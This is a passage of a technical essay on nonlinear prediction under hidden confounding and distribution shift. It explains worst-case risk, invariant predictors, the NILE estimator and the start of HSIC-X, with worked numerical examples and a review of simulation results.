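# Control functions and independent instruments for nonlinear prediction under hidden confounding and distribution shift

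## Hidden confounding, exogenous variables and worst-case prediction

A regression predicts an outcome Y from covariates X using the function with the smallest average error on a training sample. The function keeps that accuracy on new data if they follow the same distribution. Often they don't, as when a hospital adopts a model from another hospital, or an agency applies a model of house prices to a region where nobody collected training data. This is called a distribution shift, and hidden confounding makes it more damaging. A hidden confounder H is an unobserved variable that affects both X and Y, so part of the association between X and Y comes from H rather than from an effect of X on Y. That part can weaken or vanish when the distribution of X shifts.

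Econometricians have worked on hidden confounding since the late 1920s, mostly to estimate causal effects. Their main tool is an exogenous variable, which changes the covariates but is unrelated to the confounder. More recently, statisticians have used the same kind of variable to find which part of a predictor stays reliable under a distribution shift. The answer is fairly complete for linear models, but for nonlinear models there are several competing methods, including NILE, HSIC-X, the boosted control function and anchor boosting, each of which needs its own extra assumptions.

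### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation describes how a variable comes about, which is more than a description of what it correlates with. The setting needs two of them:

X = g(Z) + V

Y = f0(X) + U

The function f0 is the causal function, and the outcome error U is the part of Y that f0(X) does not explain. The covariate error V is the part of X that Z does not explain. The analyst observes the exogenous variable Z in training. Z shifts the covariates and is independent of the hidden confounder H, and so of U and V. U and V depend on each other because H enters both, and this dependence is what "hidden confounding" means in these equations.

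*Exploiting Independent Instruments* (Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard example from labour economics. X is a person's years of education, Y is the logarithm of their wage, and Z is whether they grew up near a four-year college. H could be a trait such as ability, which no survey records properly and which could raise both education and wages.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. In a randomised drug trial, a coin flip replaces the process that normally decides who gets the drug, while the body's response to the drug stays the same. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, calls the underlying assumption autonomy (the mechanisms of a system do not influence each other) and stresses that observational data cannot refute such causal assumptions. The analyst has to argue for them from knowledge of the subject. A milder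 intervention changes only the distribution of Z and leaves g, f0 and the joint distribution of U and V unchanged. Most guarantees in this field concern this milder kind of shift. Interventions on the covariates themselves come in several types, with different consequences.

In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) treat the structural model as a technical device. It has to produce the right training and test distributions, but any other causal claim one might read into it need not be true.

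Z can be a number or a label, such as the hospital or experimental batch that a row of data came from. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler and colleagues, 2018) covers both group labels and numerical variables that are available in training but not at test time. A hospital label doesn't help as an ordinary covariate when the test data come from a hospital that was not in the training set.

An instrument is an exogenous variable that affects the outcome only through the covariates. College proximity is an instrument for education only if living near a college affects wages solely through schooling, which is disputable. Prediction requires a somewhat weaker condition. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, allow a direct linear effect of Z on Y as long as X and V together determine that effect. Suppose X = Z + V and Y = X + Z + U. Substituting Z = X − V gives Y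 = 2X + (U − V), which has no direct effect of Z but has a new slope and outcome error. The slope 2 is no longer the causal effect of X. But the two models give identical distributions of X and Y under shifts in Z, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which one is true.

### Worst-case risk

The worst-case risk of a predictor f over a set of possible test distributions is its largest expected squared error E[(Y − f(X))²] under any distribution in the set. A worst-case optimal predictor has the smallest attainable worst-case risk. If we knew how likely each test distribution was, we could instead minimise an average of the risks weighted by these probabilities. Minimising the worst-case risk is the natural choice when we don't know the probabilities, or when failing badly on even one distribution would do serious harm.

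Worst-case risk depends on the set of distributions considered. If the set is unrestricted, every predictor has infinite worst-case risk, because for any predictor f and any number c there is a distribution in which Y = f(X) + c, which gives a squared error of c². A common restriction is to take all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, measured for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance. Such a set is mathematically convenient, but a small distance limit excludes large shifts, even harmless ones, and a large limit admits distributions that no real process would generate. Structural equations instead define the set as the distributions that arise from the training model under specified interventions, and some of these distributions can be arbitrarily far from the training distribution by any usual measure.

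If the set contains only the training distribution, the regression function E[Y | X] is optimal. If it contains every intervention that fixes X at some value, the causal function is optimal. Most practical cases lie between these extremes.

### An example with one covariate

Let X = Z + V and Y = X + U with U = 2V + noise, where Z, V and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal slope is 1. V acts as the hidden confounder because it affects X and also affects Y through U.

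In training, X has variance 2 and covariance 2 with U, so least squares has slope 1 + 2/2 = 2. Its residual is Y − 2X = V + noise − Z, with variance 3. The causal predictor's residual is U, with variance 4 + 1 = 5. The least-squares slope is causally wrong, but it predicts better on the training distribution because a high X tends to come with a high V, which raises Y.

If Z has variance k² at test time and nothing else changes, the least squares predictor has error k² + 2. The causal predictor still has error 5, however Z changes. The two errors are equal at k² = 3, and the causal predictor has the lower error when k² is larger.

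Christiansen and colleagues split the risk of any predictor f into the squared distance between f0(X) and f(X), the variance of U, and twice the expected product of U with f0(X) − f(X). For the slope 2, these terms are k² + 1, 5 and −4. The first term is the error from using the wrong slope, and it grows as Z spreads, while the reduction of 4 from exploiting the confounding stays fixed. The relation between Y and X also changes, even though the equation for Y does not. The best slope for predicting Y from X under the shifted distribution is (k² + 3)/(k² + 1), which is 2 in training and approaches 1 as k² grows. Hidden confounding therefore violates the usual assumption of covariate shift methods that the distribution of Y given X stays fixed.

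| Variance of Z at test time | Error of least squares (slope 2) | Error of the causal slope (1) | Best slope for this variance | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 (training) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 11 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

For any fixed slope, the error never falls as the variance of Z rises. The best slope for k² = 3 is therefore also the worst-case optimal slope over all variances up to 3, and it does better than both the least squares slope and the causal slope. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, prove a general version of this for linear models. Causal models are optimal under arbitrarily strong interventions but need not be optimal under bounded ones, where the optimal choice is a K-class estimator. The K-class is a family of econometric estimators that includes least squares and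 two-stage least squares (the standard instrumental variable estimator). These estimators add a penalty to the least squares loss for correlation between the residual and Z, and the weight of the penalty determines how strong a shift the guarantee covers. Anchor regression is based on the same compromise.

The compromise requires a bound on the shift. If k² turns out to be 9, the slope 1.5 has an error of 0.25 × 9 + 2.25 + 1 = 5.5, which is larger than the causal slope's error.

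None of this is possible without Z. If all the variables are Gaussian, the pair (X, Y) in the example has the same distribution as in a world with causal slope 2, no confounding and an independent outcome error of variance 3. In both worlds X has variance 2, Y has variance 11 and their covariance is 4. Jakobsen uses a pair of models of this type to show that hidden confounding can leave the causal effect undetermined even when one knows the form of the equations. Observing Z distinguishes the two worlds, because the residual Y − 2X has covariance −1 with Z in the confounded world and 0 in the unconfounded one.

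### When Z moves only some of the covariates

An invariant function is a predictor whose residual Y − f(X) has the same distribution under every shift considered. The causal function is always invariant to shifts in Z, since its residual is U. In the example above, no other linear predictor is invariant, because any slope b ≠ 1 leaves a term (1 − b)Z in the residual.

With more covariates there can be many invariant functions. Keep the example, rename its covariate X1, and add a second covariate X2 = V + W, where W is independent of everything else and has variance 1. X2 responds to the confounder but not to Z, and it has no effect on Y. (Think of a laboratory value that reflects how ill a patient is, in a study where Z is the hospital and hospitals differ in how they treat patients but not in how ill they are.)

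The causal function is still x1, with error 5. But X2 carries information about V, and no shift in Z can spoil it. The predictor X1 + X2 has residual

Y − X1 − X2 = 2V + noise − V − W = V − W + noise,

which does not contain Z at all. Its variance is 3, in training and under every shift in Z. So it beats the causal function everywhere, by the same margin. Least squares on both covariates has slopes 5/3 and 2/3 and error (4k² + 17)/9, which comes to about 2.33 in training and overtakes 3 once k² exceeds 2.5.

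Partial invariance means that Z disturbs only part of the confounded information in the covariates, and the rest is safe to use for prediction. The coefficient 1 on X2 would badly mislead a researcher who wants the effect of X2 on Y, which is zero, but a forecaster should still use it. Saengkyongam and colleagues observe the same thing in a simulation with two hidden confounders, only one of which enters a covariate that Z moves. The true causal function was the most stable predictor in that simulation, but it was needlessly conservative and predicted poorly when the shifts were small.

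The part that Z does not affect can be a combination of covariates. For example, if Z adds the same amount to X1 and X2, their difference X1 − X2 does not change. Gnecco and colleagues write the general linear case as X = MZ + V, where M is a matrix. The combinations dᵀX that Z does not affect are those with Mᵀd = 0. If there are p covariates and Z moves them in q independent directions, there are p − q independent combinations of this kind.

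The invariant most predictive function is the invariant function with the smallest training error. In the example, it is X1 + X2. The boosted control function targets this function, whereas NILE and HSIC-X target the causal function.

### Why linear models are easy

Suppose f0(x) = β·x and consider a linear predictor b·x. Write d = b − β for its distance from the causal coefficients. Its residual is

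Y − b·X = U − d·V − d·MZ.

Z enters the residual only through the term d·MZ. Since U and V are independent of Z, the residual's covariance with Z comes entirely from this term. As long as Z varies in all directions in training, that covariance is zero exactly when Mᵀd = 0. The term then disappears, and the residual is U − d·V under any distribution of Z.

So the moment restriction E[(Y − b·X)Z] = 0 holds for every invariant linear function b·X and for no others. (A moment restriction requires the residual to be uncorrelated with chosen functions of Z, here Z itself.) Checking it on training data gives a guarantee for all shifts in Z, including values of Z far from any in the sample. The guarantee also determines the best predictor when the shifts are unbounded. If Mᵀd ≠ 0, a predictor's error at Z = z contains the term (d·Mz)², and some choice of z makes this term arbitrarily large. Each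 invariant predictor has the same error at every z, so the one with the lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error.

In the example with two covariates, the restriction is 1 − b1 = 0, which leaves b2 free. The setting is under-identified. More than one causal function is compatible with the training distribution, because a true effect of X2 and a purely confounded association could produce the same data. Econometricians would normally stop there or look for another instrument, but the ambiguity does not harm prediction, because minimizing training error among the admissible predictors still gives b2 = 1. Jakobsen and Peters turn this into a finite-sample procedure called PULSE, which selects the best-predicting coefficients among those for which a statistical test does not reject zero correlation between the residual and Z.

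### What fails for nonlinear functions

Without linearity, the moment restriction also admits functions that are not invariant. In the example with one covariate, if Z has a symmetric distribution such as the Gaussian, the residual of the predictor X + c(X² − 2) is uncorrelated with Z for every c, because E[X²Z] = 0 by symmetry. Yet the mean of the residual given Z is −c(Z² − 1), which depends on Z unless c = 0. The restriction is a single equation, which was enough to determine an unknown slope but cannot determine an arbitrary function.

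The obvious fix is to require the residual to have mean zero for every value of Z or, more strictly, to be statistically independent of Z, as HSIC-X does. Gnecco and colleagues construct a small model in which even these stronger conditions are problematic.

Let X = Z + V and Y = V + noise, with V and the noise independent and uniform between −1 and 1. X has no effect on Y, so the causal function is f0 = 0 and its error is 2/3 under any shift. In training, let Z be either −1 or 1. Then X is negative when Z = −1 and positive when Z = 1, so the sign of X determines Z, and therefore V = X − Z. The predictor that equals x + 1 for negative x and x − 1 for positive x thus recovers V exactly. Its error is 1/3 and its residual is the noise, which is independent of Z, so it passes every check one could make on the training distribution.

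If we set Z = 3 at test time, X falls between 2 and 4, where there are no training data. We assume the predictor stays constant below −2 and above 2, so it returns 1. Its error rises to 5/3, two and a half times that of the causal function.

Prediction can also fail at values of Z that occur in training, as a variant with training data at Z = 0 shows. Let Z be 0 with probability 1/6 and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. When Z = 0, the trick with the sign no longer works, and the residual is the noise plus or minus 1. These errors average to zero, so the residual still has mean zero for each value of Z. The overall training error is 1/2, again below the causal function's 2/3, so a method that looks for the best predictor under the mean-zero requirement would select this function over f0. If every test observation has Z = 0, however, its error is 4/3. The independence restriction would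 have ruled out this function, since the residual is more spread out at Z = 0 than elsewhere.

Gnecco and colleagues show that independence of the residual and Z in training implies invariance if every test distribution is a dominated shift, meaning that it gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero in training. Without that condition, independence may not imply invariance, even for functions whose values on the training range determine their values everywhere else, as the constant continuation did here.

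Usually nothing determines the values of f0 outside the training range. Two continuous functions can agree on every covariate value that occurs in training and differ elsewhere, so an instrument that identifies f0 on the training range gives no information about f0 outside it. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if f0 may be any continuous function, then for any predictor and any constant, there is a model with the same training distribution in which the predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the best attainable by at least that constant.

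## Which interventions can be guarded against, and the NILE method

Two models can produce the same training distribution but different distributions under an intervention. Each then has its own worst-case optimal predictor, and the forecaster can't determine which one to use from any amount of training data. The impossibility result for continuous functions is an example. Christiansen and colleagues work out which assumptions rule out such cases and propose an estimator, NILE, for one of the settings where those assumptions hold.

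The central definition is distribution generalization, which is relative to a class of models, a training distribution and a set of interventions. It holds if, for every ε > 0, there is a single function whose worst-case risk over the interventions is within ε of the best attainable in every model in the class that fits the training distribution. The function may depend on the training distribution, which the forecaster can estimate, but not on which of the compatible models is true. The definition allows a gap of ε because an exact optimum need not exist.

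The models are those of the previous section, X = g(Z) + V and Y = f0(X) + U, where V is a function of H and some noise, and U is a function of H and some other noise. (The paper writes A for Z.) An intervention may replace the equation for X or the distribution of Z, but must leave the equation for Y and the distribution of H unchanged.

Distribution generalization is possible if all compatible models give the same distribution of X and Y under every intervention in the set. The worst-case problem is then the same for every compatible model, so the forecaster can solve it without knowing which model is true. This condition is stronger than necessary, as confounding-removing interventions will show.

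### Types of intervention

A confounding-removing intervention makes X independent of H. In the education example, a lottery that assigned years of schooling at random would do this, because schooling would no longer depend on ability.

A confounding-preserving intervention may change X in many ways, but H can enter the new equation for X only through the old covariate error V. Formally, the new X is some function of Z, g(Z), V and new independent noise. For example, a law that added one year to everyone's schooling would give X = g(Z) + V + 1. Any intervention on Z also has this form, because it changes g(Z) but not V.

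Fixing X at a constant is both confounding-removing and confounding-preserving. If V is the sum of a contribution from H and independent noise, setting X equal to the noise alone is confounding-removing but not confounding-preserving, because V does not generally determine the noise. Some interventions are neither, and these cause the problems described below. The paper calls a set of interventions well-behaved if all of them are confounding-preserving or at least one is confounding-removing.

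It also matters whether an intervention keeps the covariates X within the range seen in training (support-reducing) or produces values outside it (support-extending). With several covariates, an intervention can keep each one between its training minimum and maximum and still be support-extending, if it produces a combination of values that never occurred in training.

Some models in which Y affects a covariate can also be rewritten to fit the framework. Suppose X1 affects Y and Y affects X2. Substituting the equation for Y into the one for X2 removes the arrow from Y to X2, but the noise in Y now enters both X2 and Y, so it acts as a hidden confounder. The rewriting can change the type of an intervention, so the analyst has to check the type in the rewritten model. Christiansen and colleagues leave open how to test from data whether an intervention is confounding-removing, confounding-preserving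 or neither, so for now the analyst has to argue this from knowledge of the subject.

### When the causal function is optimal

Under a confounding-removing intervention, X is independent of U, so a predictor f has error E[(f0(X) − f(X))²] + Var(U), which is at least Var(U). The causal function f0 has error Var(U) under every intervention. So if the set contains at least one confounding-removing intervention, the causal function achieves the lowest possible worst-case risk, Var(U) (Proposition 3.1 of the paper).

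Adding a single intervention can change which slope has the lower worst-case risk, as the one-covariate example from the previous section shows. There X = Z + V, the causal slope is 1 and Var(U) = 5. With the variance of Z limited to 3, the best slope was 1.5, with a worst-case risk of 4. Now suppose the set also includes an intervention that draws X at random with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of everything else. Under this intervention, the slope 1.5 has risk 0.25 + 5 = 5.25, while the causal slope has risk 5. The causal slope therefore has the lower worst-case risk, although 1.5 still has lower risk under every other intervention in the set. A forecaster who thinks the random draw very unlikely may reasonably prefer 1.5, because worst-case risk does not weight interventions by their probability.

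The proposition allows solutions other than the causal function. If the added intervention sets X to 0 instead, every slope has error 5 under that intervention, and the slope 1.5 ties with the causal slope. Proposition 3.2 shows that, for linear functions, the causal function is the unique solution if the interventions create unlimited variation in every direction of the covariate space. The example with two covariates fails this condition because no shift in Z moves X2, which is why X1 + X2 could do better than the causal function there.

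Suppose the set contains no confounding-removing intervention, and some f does at least as well as f0 in the worst case. Proposition 3.3 bounds how much the two functions can differ. Write D² for E[(f0(X) − f(X))²] under some intervention. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error of f is at least D² − 2D·sd(U) + Var(U), where sd(U) is the standard deviation of U. Since f does no worse than f0, its error is at most Var(U), so D² ≤ 2D·sd(U) and hence D² ≤ 4 Var(U). The bound is loose when confounding is weak but Var(U) is large. In the example it is 20, while the slope 1.5 has a mean squared distance of only 0.25 × 4 = 1 from the causal function when Z has variance 3. A predictor reaches the bound only if f(X) − f0(X) = 2U, which changes the residual from U to −U and requires X to determine U completely.

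Proposition 3.4 covers the case where the assumed set of interventions is wrong. If the true set is smaller than the assumed one, the predictor chosen for the assumed set does no worse than the causal function, because its error is at most Var(U) across the assumed set. If the true set contains interventions outside the assumed set, its error can exceed the causal function's by any amount. The proof uses shifts of the form X = g(Z) + V + c. In the same example, with predictors of the form bX and shifts c between 0 and 1, the best slope is 5/3, with a worst-case risk of 3.67. This slope has a lower error than the causal slope until c = 2, where both have error 5, and at c = 3 its error is 7.22.

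### An impossible case

Some interventions cannot be guarded against at all, even in a linear model whose causal slope the training data determine. In Proposition 4.2 the model is

H = s·e

X = γZ + H/s + noise

Y = βX + H/s + noise

where s is an unknown positive number, e has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two noise terms are independent of each other and of everything else. In training, H enters X and Y only as H/s, which is e whatever the value of s. So s leaves no trace in the data. If γ is not zero, Z serves as an instrument and determines β, but that does not help with s.

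Now consider the intervention X := iH, with a known positive number i. This is neither confounding-removing nor confounding-preserving, because H enters X directly instead of through V. (A hospital might, for instance, start to set doses according to a measure of severity that the forecaster never sees.) Under the intervention X = i·s·e and Y = βX + e + noise, so e = X/(is) and the best slope is β + 1/(is). That slope removes e from the residual entirely. With β = 1 and i = 1:

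| Value of s | Best slope | Extra error of slope 2 | Extra error of the causal slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 81 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 9,801 | 1 |

Slope 2 is perfect if s = 1, but if s = 100, its residual is −99e plus noise, and it adds 99² = 9,801 to the error. The causal slope never adds more than 1, but it is never optimal, and the gap of 1 doesn't shrink with more data. Distribution generalization requires that the gap can be made arbitrarily small, so it fails here. A forecaster would still have good reason to pick the causal slope, because the error of any other slope can be arbitrarily large, depending on s.

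The difficulty here comes entirely from the scale of H, which is arbitrary in training but matters under the intervention. Confounding-preserving interventions avoid this because they can use H only in the form in which it already appeared in X.

### Sufficient conditions

For well-behaved sets of interventions on X, and for interventions on Z, the paper gives conditions under which distribution generalization holds. They combine three assumptions:

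1. The training distribution determines f0 on the training range of X.
2. Any two functions in the model class that agree on the training range agree everywhere.
3. The training distribution determines g at every value of Z that occurs in training or at test time.

| Intervention on | Test values of X | Sufficient assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| X (well-behaved set) | inside the training range | 1 |
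| X (well-behaved set) | outside the training range | 1 and 2 |
| Z | inside the training range | 1 and 3 |
| Z | outside the training range | 1, 2 and 3 |

The first row holds because the causal function is optimal when the set contains a confounding-removing intervention, and by assumption 1 the training distribution determines that function wherever it is needed. The forecaster does not need to know how X will be distributed at test time.

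If all the interventions are confounding-preserving, the causal function f0 is generally not optimal, but a forecaster who knows it can use the training data to simulate test data. The forecaster computes U = Y − f0(X) and V = X − g(Z) for each training observation, where g(Z) is the conditional mean of X given Z. This gives the joint distribution of Z, V and U. To simulate a shift of size c, the forecaster replaces each X by X + c and each Y by f0(X + c) + U. The forecaster can do this for every intervention in the set and then look for the function with the smallest worst-case risk. That search may be hard in practice, since explicit solutions exist only in a few cases.

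Interventions on Z require assumption 3 because they affect X through g. If Z takes only values seen in training, continuity of g is enough. If Z takes new values, g must be extrapolated, just as f0 must be when X leaves its training range.

Assumption 1 is not always necessary. Anchor regression works without it when all the equations are linear and the shifts in Z have limited strength. It is also unnecessary when Z is a label and every label at test time occurred in training. If Z is the hospital, for example, a shift then changes only the proportions of patients from each known hospital. The error under any such mixture is a weighted average of the errors in the individual hospitals, so the forecaster can minimise the largest of these without knowing f0. This matters in practice because, according to *Distribution Generalization with Instrumental Variables* (Pfister, 2022), many prediction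 tasks do not allow full identification of the causal function. The boosted control function is built for that case.

### Shifts outside the training range

Assumption 2 is the restrictive one. It holds for linear combinations of a fixed, finite list of functions, such as cubic polynomials, if any combination that is zero throughout the training range is zero everywhere. It also holds for differentiable functions that continue as straight lines outside the training range.

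Without a restriction of this kind, generalization to support-extending interventions is impossible, by Proposition 4.7. The proof takes any proposed predictor and constructs an alternative causal function that equals f0 on the training range and equals the predictor plus a large constant on some region outside it. This alternative fits the training data exactly as well as f0 does.

A weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose every function in the class has a slope of at most L in absolute value, and no test value of X lies farther than r from the training range. Two functions that agree on the training range can then differ by at most 2rL at test time, since each can move at most rL from its value at the nearest training point. Christiansen and colleagues turn this into bounds on the gap between the worst-case risk of a suitable predictor and the best attainable:

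- If every intervention is confounding-removing, the gap is at most 4r²L².
- If at least one is, the gap is at most 4r²L² + 4rL·sd(U).
- If all are confounding-preserving, the gap is at most 12r²L² + 32rL·sd(U), for a predictor that is exactly optimal in one of the compatible models.

The first two bounds apply to any function in the class that equals f0 on the training range. With L = 1, r = 0.5 and Var(U) = 5, the three bounds are 1, about 5.5 and about 38.8. The causal function's error in such a model is 5, so the last bound has little practical use. Whether it could be made much smaller is an open question.

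Proposition 4.9 shows that a linear f0 does not guarantee generalization when the interventions act on Z. Suppose g can be any continuous function and the interventions fix Z at values in a bounded region that extends beyond the training values. Then generalization fails whenever U and V are correlated.

The running example shows why. With a slope of 1 + d and Z fixed at z, the error is d²(g(z)² + 1) − 4d + 5. Suppose Z stayed between −1 and 1 in training, where g(z) = z, and may take any value between −3 and 3 at test time. If g(z) = z continues to hold, the best slope is 1.2, with a worst-case risk of 4.6. But the training data are equally consistent with a g that bends upwards after z = 1 and reaches 30 at z = 3, where the slope 1.2 would have an error of 40.24. The causal slope of 1 has error 5 in both models, although in each model a slightly larger slope would do better at every z.

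To give a guarantee for new values of Z, a nonlinear version of anchor regression therefore needs an assumption about how those values affect the covariates, even if the outcome equation is linear. The problem is harder when Z is a hospital label and the hospital was not in the training set, because labels have no order along which to extrapolate g. A new hospital can also shift X outside its training range, in which case Proposition 4.7 applies.

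### How NILE works

NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator) uses an instrument Z to estimate the causal function f0 and extends the estimate linearly outside the training range. Earlier nonlinear instrumental variable methods mostly recovered f0 only inside that range, while linear methods could extrapolate but required f0 to be linear everywhere. NILE allows f0 to be nonlinear inside the training range and assumes it is linear only outside.

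The method uses one covariate and one exogenous variable. Inside an interval [a, b], it represents the function as a weighted sum of k B-splines, B1(x), …, Bk(x). Each B-spline is a smooth bump made of cubic pieces and is nonzero only on a short stretch of the interval. The unknowns are the k weights, collected in a vector θ. Outside the interval, the function follows its tangent line at the nearer endpoint. The weights therefore determine the function on the whole real line, and assumption 2 holds by construction.

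With k unknown weights, the method needs at least k moment restrictions, and a single Z supplies only one. NILE makes more of them by transforming Z with a second set of B-splines, C1(Z), …, Ck(Z), and requiring the residual to be uncorrelated with each:

E[Cj(Z)(Y − B(X)·θ)] = 0 for j = 1, …, k.

In the previous section, the predictor X + c(X² − 2) satisfied the single restriction based on Z for every c. A second restriction based on Z² would rule out every c except 0, because for a standard Gaussian Z, the expected product of the predictor's residual with Z² is −2c.

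One could now run two-stage least squares with the k transformed instruments, but this works badly when k is large compared with the sample size n. In the extreme case k = n, the transformed instruments can reproduce any set of residuals exactly, and the two-stage estimate coincides with ordinary least squares, confounding included. NILE instead minimises a sum of three terms:

‖Y − Bθ‖² + λ‖P(Y − Bθ)‖² + γθᵀKθ

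Here Y is the vector of observed outcomes and Bθ the vector of predictions, so the first term is the ordinary squared error. The matrix P performs a smoothed regression on the transformed instruments, so P(Y − Bθ) is the part of the residuals that a smooth function of Z can predict, which should be zero for a causal function. The third term is γ times the integrated squared second derivative of the fitted curve, a standard penalty for wiggliness.

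The weight λ does the same job as in the K-class estimators for linear models. At λ = 0 the method is penalised least squares, and as λ grows it approaches two-stage least squares. The algorithm chooses it as follows:

1. Set a and b to the smallest and largest observed X, and place the knots of the splines at equal distances.
2. Choose the amount of smoothing in P by tenfold cross-validation, for predicting Y from Z.
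3. Choose γ by tenfold cross-validation, for predicting Y from X.
4. Find the smallest λ for which a statistical test at the 5% level does not reject the hypothesis that the residuals are unrelated to Z. The test statistic normally falls as λ rises, so a binary search finds the value quickly.
5. Multiply γ by 1 + λ and fit the weights one final time.

The fourth step comes from PULSE and keeps the variance of the estimate low. If no λ passes, one can use two-stage least squares instead. The fifth step is a heuristic correction, needed because adding the second term can inflate the fitting error by a factor of up to 1 + λ, which would reduce the relative weight of the penalty on wiggliness.

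The choice of test matters because a test with little power accepts a λ that is too small and leaves confounding in the estimate. In the paper's numerical experiments, the test that PULSE uses had low power when k was large. By default, NILE uses a different test, whose null hypothesis is that the residual has mean zero and the same variance at every value of Z.

In principle, the construction extends to several covariates with multivariate splines, but the number of weights grows so quickly that computation becomes burdensome even with few covariates.

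### What the consistency result covers

Proposition 5.1 states that, as the sample grows, NILE's worst-case risk converges to the best attainable for any set of interventions on X or Z that contains at least one confounding-removing intervention. The interventions may be support-extending, but E[X²] must be uniformly bounded over the set. The proposition also requires a rank condition, which ensures that the k moment restrictions determine the k weights, and a test that detects any fixed departure from the true weights in large samples.

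The proof has two cases. With hidden confounding, every fixed λ leaves some bias, which the test eventually detects, so the chosen λ tends to infinity and the estimate behaves like two-stage least squares. Without confounding, λ may stay small, but least squares is already consistent.

Two of the conditions are demanding. The theorem concerns an idealised version of NILE with a fixed interval and fixed knots, and it assumes that f0 belongs exactly to the resulting family of functions. That assumption includes linear extrapolation, which no training data can confirm.

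The result is also limited for forecasting because it requires a confounding-removing intervention. NILE estimates the causal function, so in large samples its error stays at about Var(U) even when the shifts in Z are bounded and another predictor would have a lower error.

### Experiments

The main simulations draw Z, H and two noise variables independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and set

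X = αZ·Z + αH·H + αε·noise

Y = f0(X) + 0.3H + 0.2·noise

The squares of the three α coefficients sum to 1, so X always has variance 1/3 while the strength of the instrument and of the confounding can vary. Each sample has 200 observations. NILE fits weights for 50 splines, which is feasible with so little data only because of the smoothing penalties. The causal functions are random natural cubic splines that are linear outside the 5% and 95% quantiles of X.

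Christiansen and colleagues compare NILE with NPREGIV-1, a nonparametric instrumental variable method from a standard R package, and with a version of NILE that fixes λ at 0, which extrapolates linearly but does not adjust for the confounding. The interventions fix X at any value between −x and x, for x up to 2, and they average the worst-case risk over 100 random causal functions per setting. The lowest attainable worst-case risk is Var(U) = 0.13/3, or about 0.043.

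Without confounding, the average λ was 0.015 and NILE was practically identical to least squares, as it should be. At two increasing levels of confounding, the average λ rose to 2.41 and then 5.14, and least squares became increasingly biased. NPREGIV-1 was slightly better than NILE inside the training range but lost accuracy under stronger interventions, where NILE had the lowest risk. At the strongest level of confounding, X could not exceed about 1.39 in training, so interventions up to 2 are well outside the training range.

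Surprisingly, NILE's advantage in extrapolation grew with the confounding. The authors suspect a side effect of the fifth step, where a larger λ also means a larger γ and a smoother curve, which happens to suit the functions in the simulation. They have no theorem to support this. The design also favours NILE more generally because every simulated causal function extrapolates linearly, which NILE assumes but NPREGIV-1 does not.

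Other simulations varied the strength of the instrument. When αZ = 0, Z has no influence on X, and NILE coincides with least squares. This avoids the erratic estimates that weak instruments often cause, but it does not remove the confounding. If Z does not affect X, the residual of any function of X has the same mean at every value of Z, so nearly every function passes the test. Passing is therefore evidence that a function is causal only if the instrument is strong enough to make wrong functions fail.

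A simulation from the paper that introduced Kernel IV, another nonlinear instrumental variable method, tests accuracy inside the training range. In it, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and f0 is a steep S-shaped curve built from logarithms. Across 40 simulations, NILE had a lower mean squared error than Kernel IV, Deep IV, Sieve IV, a second version of NPREGIV and a kernel regression that ignores confounding, especially in large samples. Some of these methods split the data between their two stages, which might put them at a disadvantage, but NILE still had clearly lower error when it used only half the data. In the main simulations, however, NPREGIV-1 was more accurate than NILE inside the range, so the best method there seems to depend on the function and the design.

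Another experiment tested what happens when f0 does not extrapolate linearly. It set all three α coefficients to the same value and added a quadratic term to f0 beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles of X, with a random curvature between −κ and κ on each side, for κ from 0 to 4. The worst-case risk rose with κ, and prediction under strong interventions became difficult. Linear extrapolation still did better than the alternatives, even for large κ, but its error can be large in absolute terms. A curvature of 4 moves f0 away from its tangent by 2 at a distance of 1 beyond the quantile, so a predictor that follows the tangent has a squared error of about 4 there, roughly 90 times the attainable 0.043.

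## HSIC-X: identifying a nonlinear causal function from independent instruments

NILE turns one exogenous variable into many moment restrictions by transforming it with splines. This doesn't work when Z takes only two values, such as whether a person grew up near a college, because every function of such a Z has the form a + bZ and so there are only two restrictions. Economists with such an instrument usually assume that f0 is linear. Loh (2019) writes in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Independent, Discrete Instruments* that this assumption is rarely justified in practice. HSIC-X, the method of Saengkyongam and colleagues, can estimate a nonlinear function even from a binary Z. It requires the residual to be statistically independent of Z, so that Z doesn't predict the residual's mean, its spread or anything else about its distribution.

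### Why an instrument is usually independent

Researchers often defend an instrument with a causal graph. In the schooling example, they would argue that college proximity affects wages only through education and is unconnected to the unobserved causes of wages. If that is right, U is a function of H and noise, neither of which is connected to Z. U is then independent of Z, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation.

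It is hard to think of an argument that the average error is the same near and far from colleges that would not also apply to its spread. Dunker (2015), in *Convergence of the risk for nonparametric IV quantile regression*, observes that econometricians normally claim full independence when they defend an instrument. *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models* (2022) makes the same point about models of consumer demand, and adds that a method based on the mean alone uses only part of the available information. *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2025) assumes that Z and the hidden confounder are independent, but still identifies the causal function from conditional means.

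### The two restrictions

Suppose f0(x) = φ(x)·θ0, where φ is a known list of p functions, such as x, x² and x³, and θ0 contains their unknown weights. The equation for Y is the same as before. The covariates may now be any function of Z, H and noise, so Z and H can interact, which X = g(Z) + V does not allow. A candidate θ has the residual

Y − φ(X)·θ = U + φ(X)·τ, where τ = θ0 − θ.

The moment restriction is E[η(Z)(Y − φ(X)·θ)] = 0, where η is a list of functions of Z that the analyst chooses. It identifies θ0 if and only if E[η(Z)φ(X)ᵀ]τ = 0 implies τ = 0. This rank condition requires at least as many functions of Z as unknown weights.

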